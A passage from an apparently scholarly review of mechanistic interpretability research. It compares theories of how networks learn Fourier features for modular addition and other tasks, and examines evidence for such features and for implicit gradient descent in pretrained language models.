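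This account is related to the margin proof. For small weights, the cross-entropy loss is roughly a constant, minus the correct answer's score, plus the average of all the scores. Lowering it therefore raises the average class-weighted margin, the quantity that Morwani and colleagues maximised to find the best neuron. The proof identifies the neuron with the largest margin, and the growth equations describe how a neuron develops towards it during training. All frequencies give the same maximum margin, so the frequency a neuron will reach can be predicted from the equations but not from the proof.

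The equations hold only while the scores are too small to affect the network's predictions much. Later, neurons influence one another through the errors that remain in their combined output.

### The order in which frequencies appear

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues include part of that later interaction in *Alternating Gradient Flows*. They consider networks whose starting weights are so small that the loss falls in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. They divide the neurons into dormant ones, which are still too small to affect the output, and active ones. Their approximation repeats two steps:

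1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output best matches the network's remaining error, and grows. The first to reach a fixed size becomes active.
2. The active neurons adjust together to minimise the loss, which changes the remaining error and therefore what the dormant neurons pursue next.

To apply this to modular addition, the team replaced one-hot inputs with a more general encoding. They chose a list $x$ of $p$ numbers and represented each number $a$ by $x$ shifted by $a$ places. The network has to output $x$ shifted by $a+b$ places. A one-hot list contains all frequencies equally, but other lists favour some of them.

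In the first step, a dormant neuron's match with the error is greatest when its weights are three cosine waves at the strongest frequency in $x$. Their amplitudes are the same as in Theorem 7, and their phases follow the same rule, apart from a shift to account for the phase of $x$. Kunin and colleagues also proved that there are no other local maxima, so a dormant neuron can't get stuck with a mixture of frequencies. Once at least six neurons have learned a frequency, they can remove it from the error completely, and the remaining dormant neurons start learning the next strongest.

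In their example, $p$ is 20 and $x$ is the sum of three cosine waves, with Fourier coefficients of 10 at frequency 1, 5 at frequency 3 and 2.5 at frequency 5. The network has 18 squaring neurons. Each frequency adds its squared coefficient, divided by $p$, to the loss, so the theory predicts plateaus at 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31 before the loss reaches 0.

The trained network learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and simulating the two-step approximation from the same starting weights closely reproduced the course of training. For neurons of equal starting size, the lower bound on the wait for a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the bound eight times as large.

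An analysis of the optimum gives the final network, with all three frequencies, but not the order in which it learns them. With one-hot inputs, though, all the coefficients are equal, so no frequency is strongest and the theory can't predict which is learned first. The random starting weights then determine which comes first, as He and colleagues describe.

The theory also has gaps. Kunin and colleagues have proved that their approximation converges to gradient flow, but only for a very simple kind of linear network. For modular addition, they assume that a group of neurons with the same frequency becomes active at the same time.

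### Linear attention learns one direction at a time

Linear attention can also learn in stages. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe (2025) showed that a linear attention layer learns to use the principal components of the inputs one after another. The first component is the direction in which the inputs vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The loss drops each time the layer learns to use another component.

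Kunin and colleagues derive the same stages for a layer with several heads, each with a single key vector and a single query vector. They start the parameters that the task doesn't need at zero, where they stay. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $v_i$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ the total variance, the prediction after $k$ stages with $n$ examples is

$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+(n+1)\lambda_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j\,(x_j^\top v_i)(v_i^\top x).$$

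After the last stage, this is exactly the preconditioned gradient step that Ahn and colleagues found to be optimal.

The layer can stay away from the optimum for a long time, as in the earlier case with ten examples and input variances of 4 and 0.25. The squared error starts at 4.25 and falls to 0.93 after the first stage and 0.84 after the second. The minimum wait for a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so if the heads start at equal size, the second direction takes at least 256 times as long to learn as the first. A layer trained for a moderate time would have nearly the lowest possible loss and still ignore one of its two inputs. Someone who compared its weights with the optimum might conclude that the theory was wrong, when the real reason for the mismatch was that training had not finished.

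### Deriving the basis from the training data

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) want to predict from the training data that the weights form waves instead of some other pattern. They object that the analysis by He and colleagues assumes that waves are relevant, because it begins by writing the weights as a sum of waves.

When the weights are small, the main term of the gradient depends on the data through conditional probabilities called probability signatures. For each value $x$ of the first number, a table gives the probability that the second number is $y$ and the answer is $z$. In modular addition, the answer is always $x+y$, so the table for $x$ is proportional to a matrix $S_x$ that shifts a list by $x$ places.

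The shift matrices have common eigenvectors, which are lists that a shift only multiplies by a constant. If shifting a list $q$ by one place multiplies it by $\omega$, then $q(y+1) = \omega\,q(y)$. Shifting $p$ times restores the original list, so $\omega^p = 1$, and the only solutions are the waves of the discrete Fourier transform. The gradient, written in terms of these waves, separates into independent equations for each frequency. These equations are much like those of He and colleagues but have separate weights for the two inputs.

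Weight decay reduces every frequency at a constant rate, so a neuron shrinks towards zero unless one of its frequencies grows fast enough to overcome the decay. In a network with 2,000 neurons trained on addition modulo 113, most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew had nearly single-frequency weights.

Wang and colleagues also compared a full network with their simplified equations, starting both from the same weights. The network had 50 neurons with a smooth activation called GELU and was trained on addition modulo 7. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and 93% of those had the frequency the equations predicted. Addition modulo 7 has three possible frequencies, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The agreement is impressive, but it comes from roughly 25 neurons on a very small task.

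They then applied the method to XOR, which compares two binary numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, so 5 XOR 3 is 6 because 101 and 011 differ in their first two bits. For numbers from 0 to 63, the common eigenvectors form the Hadamard basis. Each eigenvector is a list with one entry per number and corresponds to a set of bit positions. The entry is +1 if the number has an even number of 1s in those positions and −1 otherwise. These lists suit XOR because the entry for $a$ XOR $b$ is the product of the entries for $a$ and $b$. Neurons in the trained networks did come to concentrate on single lists, with the same list in both inputs and the output.

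However, Morwani and colleagues' theorem on finite groups makes the same prediction. The numbers from 0 to 63 form a group under XOR, and its 63 non-trivial representations are the Hadamard lists other than the constant one. The theorem's condition holds because the characters of these representations sum to −1 for every element except the identity. Each neuron in a max-margin network therefore uses one Hadamard list, and the network as a whole uses all 63. The XOR experiment supports both theories equally.

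The objection about the Fourier basis also seems weaker than it sounds. Any list of $p$ numbers is a sum of waves, so writing the weights this way doesn't assume that a neuron will end up with only one wave. He and colleagues derive that outcome from the growth equations, and Morwani and colleagues derive it from the margin. Wang and colleagues are right that a researcher has to find a suitable basis for a new task, and their method offers a way to do so. But it requires the tables to have common eigenvectors. The tables for S5, where the order of multiplication matters, don't have them, but the margin theorem still applies.

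### What an optimum explains and what it leaves out

Researchers who study training directly reasonably object that proving waves have the largest margin doesn't explain how gradient descent finds them. The theorems on implicit bias guarantee only convergence to a KKT point. He et al. also describe the L2,3 penalty used in the margin proof as non-standard.

The best reply is that the two approaches explain different things. The growth equations explain why a particular neuron in a particular run ended up with frequency 3 rather than 8. Explaining why all the neurons have single frequencies and aligned phases doesn't require solving those equations again for every set of starting weights. An optimum can account for these shared features, provided that training usually gets close to it. It can also apply to runs that begin with large weights, where the growth equations are no longer a good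 approximation.

Evidence from outside neural networks complicates both explanations. Mallinar and colleagues (2025) found related features in a kernel method trained on modular arithmetic without gradient descent. Kernel methods make predictions from a measure of similarity between inputs, and this one repeatedly adjusts that measure according to how sensitive its predictions are to each part of the input.

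A kernel method has no neurons, so frequencies can't compete inside them, and the L2,3 margin isn't defined for it. The symmetry of the task probably causes the Fourier structure in both kernel methods and networks. If the similarity between two numbers depends only on their difference modulo $p$, the matrix of similarities has waves as its eigenvectors, however the matrix was produced. Fourier structure alone is therefore weak evidence for either theory. The kernel result doesn't explain why each neuron keeps one frequency or why its phases align, so it doesn't undermine the more detailed predictions of either theory.

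### Predictions that differ

One way to test the theories against each other is to change only the starting weights, keeping the task, architecture and penalty fixed. The growth equations predict that enlarging one frequency in a neuron at the start makes that frequency more likely to dominate the neuron. The set of optima stays the same, so solving for the optimum gives no reason to expect a change. The experiments of He and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues favour the growth equations on this point.

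Tian found that stronger weight decay produced smaller groups of neurons, which fits the idea that training tends toward a low-norm solution. The equations for early growth don't predict the final size of a group because they treat each neuron separately.

Stopping training at different times also distinguishes them. Both the three-cosine network and linear attention pass through long plateaus where their weights are far from optimal. Only the theories of training predict the weights there.

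The least explored test is to train networks with barely enough neurons. Wide networks contain every frequency under either theory, because even assigning each neuron a frequency at random would almost never miss one. In a narrow network, random assignment would often leave some frequencies with too few neurons to cancel the unwanted waves. The network could then reach the optimum only if neurons changed frequency later in training.

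A result from one of Tian's small networks suggests that this may happen. The network had 20 neurons and was trained on addition modulo 7. After training, each of the three frequencies had exactly six neurons. If the neurons' frequencies were independent and random, all three would have at least six neurons in only about 21% of runs. One network isn't enough evidence, but repeating the experiment with many seeds and recording when neurons switch frequency would show whether the early competition is final.

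## Arithmetic and in-context learning in pretrained language models

Language models can add numbers and pick up patterns from examples in their prompts, which are versions of the two tasks the theorists analysed. None of the theorems covers a deep transformer trained to predict text, but researchers have looked in these models for the algorithms the theorists derived, with more success for arithmetic than for in-context learning.

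### How ordinary addition differs

The proof of Theorem 7 shifts every number around a circle, so it fails for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around. A simple solution without waves is to score each candidate answer $c$ by $2(a+b)c - c^2$, which is highest at $c = a+b$. This solution needs great precision, though. For 15 + 93, the right answer scores 11,664 and its neighbours score 11,663.

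Waves with short periods make it easier to tell the right answer from neighbouring numbers. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so ordinary addition contains addition modulo 10. A wave of period 10 can peak at every number ending in 8, and a rough estimate between 104 and 112 then leaves only 108. This wave gives the right answer a score 0.19 higher than its neighbours, while a wave of the same height with period 520 separates them by only 0.00007.

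### Long and short waves in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that different layers of GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, contribute different information about a sum. They fine-tuned the model on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in words, and it answered 99.7% of held-out questions correctly. They then converted each layer's output into scores for the possible answers. Some layers gave high scores to all numbers close to the right answer, and others to all numbers with the same remainder as the right answer after division by, for example, 2 or 10. The Fourier transform of the scores had peaks near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

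To test whether the model relied on these waves, they filtered out either the short waves (periods of about 10 or less) or the long ones from the layers' outputs. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the explanation. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

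The waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights, it developed no such peaks and reached only 94.4% accuracy, with many answers off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from random weights, but 100% when they gave it the pretrained number embeddings and kept those fixed. So training on addition alone did not produce short waves, although a network that already had them could use them to add.

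The evidence for other models is weaker. GPT-J and Phi-2 had similar peaks when prompted with four examples instead of fine-tuned. The team could examine only the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and all the errors were multiples of 10. Those errors are consistent with waves, but adding digit by digit and sometimes failing to carry would also produce them.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three pretrained models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. The researchers described the activation at a number $a$ as a combination of nine functions, namely $a$ itself and

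$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100 .$$

A line combined with a circle is a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

They tested the description by running GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, then replacing that number's activation with the one for $a$. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 8.34 on average. Using the fitted helix instead of the real activation raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The circles alone gave 82%, the nine directions in which the activations varied most gave 74%, and a ninth-degree polynomial gave 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. On three other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than the nine directions, so GPT-J probably represents numbers in other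 ways as well.

Similar codes appear when models process numbers in ordinary sentences. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built from sine waves and fitted to some numbers could decode other numbers from the activations of six models.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add using the clock algorithm, which combines two angles by multiplying coordinates. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves kept roughly 75% of the performance.

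Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the multiplication itself. Finding a helix for $a+b$ doesn't show that the model multiplies, because a model that represents every number as a helix will also represent its answer as one, however it computed the answer. The evidence therefore supports a match with the clock only in how the models represent numbers, not in how they add them. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, which may use additional methods.

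They suggest that models use circles because a line is too sensitive to noise. A line fitted GPT-J's number representations very closely ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding numbers along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. The explanation is a conjecture, though it resembles a margin argument because it favours the representation that best separates neighbouring answers.

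### Rough sums and last digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) started from the computation instead of the number code. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They approximated its MLPs with 30 million features, artificial neurons that are rarely active and often easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. They then traced which features influenced the answer to a prompt and tested the resulting hypotheses on the original model.

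For 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other detects a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9, which means the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95. The researchers call the features in the second path a lookup table, because the model appears to have memorised the sums of single digits. When they asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying a 1, which doesn't match the paths they found.

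The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text with no explicit sum. In one list of citations, the model had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36, which was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature affects the last digit, but it doesn't measure how much of Haiku's arithmetic the two paths explain. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of the mechanism.

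A lookup table and an algorithm based on waves can describe the same activations. A feature that responds to every number ending in 5 repeats every ten numbers, so it is a constant plus waves of periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. All but one of these periods are among the Fourier peaks in GPT-2-XL. A method that looks for rarely active features also tends to find separate features for separate digits, while a Fourier transform always gives waves. Deciding between the two accounts would require finding out how the model combines the last digits of the two numbers, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate either.

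### Periodic features without arithmetic

Periodic patterns in number embeddings may have nothing to do with addition. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted how often each number from 0 to 999 appears in a large collection of web text. The counts themselves have Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. The researchers found the same peaks in every language model they examined, including Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and in older word embeddings.

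They also proved that such a peak doesn't guarantee that a simple classifier can recover a number's remainder. Suppose we represent each number from 0 to 99 by the sum of its digits. This sum usually rises by 1 with each step and drops at every multiple of 10, so it has a strong wave of period 10. But 6, 15 and 24 all have the sum 6, so we can't recover the last digit from it.

The same thing happened in networks of about 300 million parameters that Fu and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens of text. A linear classifier could predict the last digit from a transformer's embeddings with about 87% accuracy, but it did no better than chance with the embeddings of an LSTM trained on the same data, although the LSTM's period-10 peak was larger.

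They then changed the training text to find the source of each property. Replacing every number with a random one, while keeping the overall frequencies the same, left the peaks in place but reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Swapping number sequences between passages, which separates the numbers from the words around them, reduced it to about 36%. Allowing only one number in each training sequence reduced it to about 50%. So the frequencies of numbers are enough to produce the peaks, but a usable code for the last digit depends on nearby words and other numbers.

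Symmetry may explain part of this, as it probably does for the kernel method trained on modular arithmetic. Fu and colleagues credit Karkada and colleagues (2026) with tracing the geometry of months and years in language models to a similar symmetry in how often words occur together, an explanation that does not involve margin maximisation.

Training on arithmetic alone can also produce the code, but only for some ways of splitting numbers into tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. To produce each token of the answer, the network therefore has to add modulo 1,000, with a possible carry. With both optimisers they tried, the classifiers recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and answer fitted into a single token, the peaks varied with the optimiser and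 the random seed, and the classifiers stayed near chance.

This contrast supports the idea behind the derivations, that the task shapes the representation. It doesn't confirm Theorem 7, which covers only prime moduli and treats all frequencies alike, and so can't explain a preference for periods 2, 5 and 10. The runs without a shared code don't contradict the theorem either, because single-token addition is a different task. Waves can result from how often numbers appear, the words around them, or modular subproblems, so finding waves in a language model is weak evidence that they have the same cause as in a max-margin network.

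### The claim of implicit gradient descent

For in-context learning, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that a language model fine-tunes itself implicitly while it reads the examples in its prompt. Their argument is that attention and gradient descent have the same mathematical form. Without the softmax, attention with keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ turns a query $q$ into

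$$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j^\top q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)\,q .$$

The bracket on the right acts like a weight matrix built from the prompt. A gradient step changes a linear layer's weights by a matrix of the same form, with the layer's inputs as keys and the corrections to its outputs, given by the loss gradient, as values.

The equation holds for any values $v_j$, but the layer performs gradient descent on a particular loss only if its values are that loss's corrections. In the regression theorem, the best layer must meet this condition because it uses the targets $y_j$ as values. No comparable result determines the values in a language model. Dai and colleagues also report behavioural evidence that in-context learning resembles explicit fine-tuning on real tasks.

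Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this debate conflates the claim that some setting of a transformer's weights performs gradient descent with the claim that models pretrained on ordinary text do so. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their small transformers only on regression prompts, so their results support the first claim but provide little evidence about the second.

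Some of Shen and colleagues' evidence against the second claim is weak. They calculate that, at the width of LLaMA-7B, the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, far more than in the real model. But rotating the coordinates of the activations fills in the zeros without changing what the layer computes, so a dense matrix could implement the same step. They also show that GPT-J's ability to learn from examples barely changed during part of training while its weights kept changing. Many settings of the weights can compute the same function, so this doesn't rule out gradient descent either.

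### Example order and real fine-tuning

Changing the order of the examples is a better test. A gradient step on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. The same is true of the optimal linear attention layer. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders and found that its output probabilities varied, as earlier studies had found for other models. This rules out an exact match with whole-batch gradient descent, but not an approximate match or a method that processes the examples one at a time, since order matters there too.

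Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning on the same examples, updating either the whole model or selected parts. The two methods performed differently on three measures, in ways that depended on the dataset, the model and the number of examples. They also changed the output probabilities differently. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

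This is strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning amounts to ordinary fine-tuning. It has less bearing on the algorithm in the regression theorem, which updates a small linear model that exists only in the activations, not the network's own weights. A language model could do something similar with a linear model that the comparisons didn't include. The evidence also doesn't contradict the theorem itself, because the theorem concerns a single layer trained on random regression problems.

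The hypothesis is hard to refute because many changes in a model's predictions can be described as a gradient step, given a suitable choice of inner model, loss and learning rate. A convincing test would specify all three in advance, predict the effect of changing one example, and then intervene on the activations that are supposed to hold the inner model's weights.
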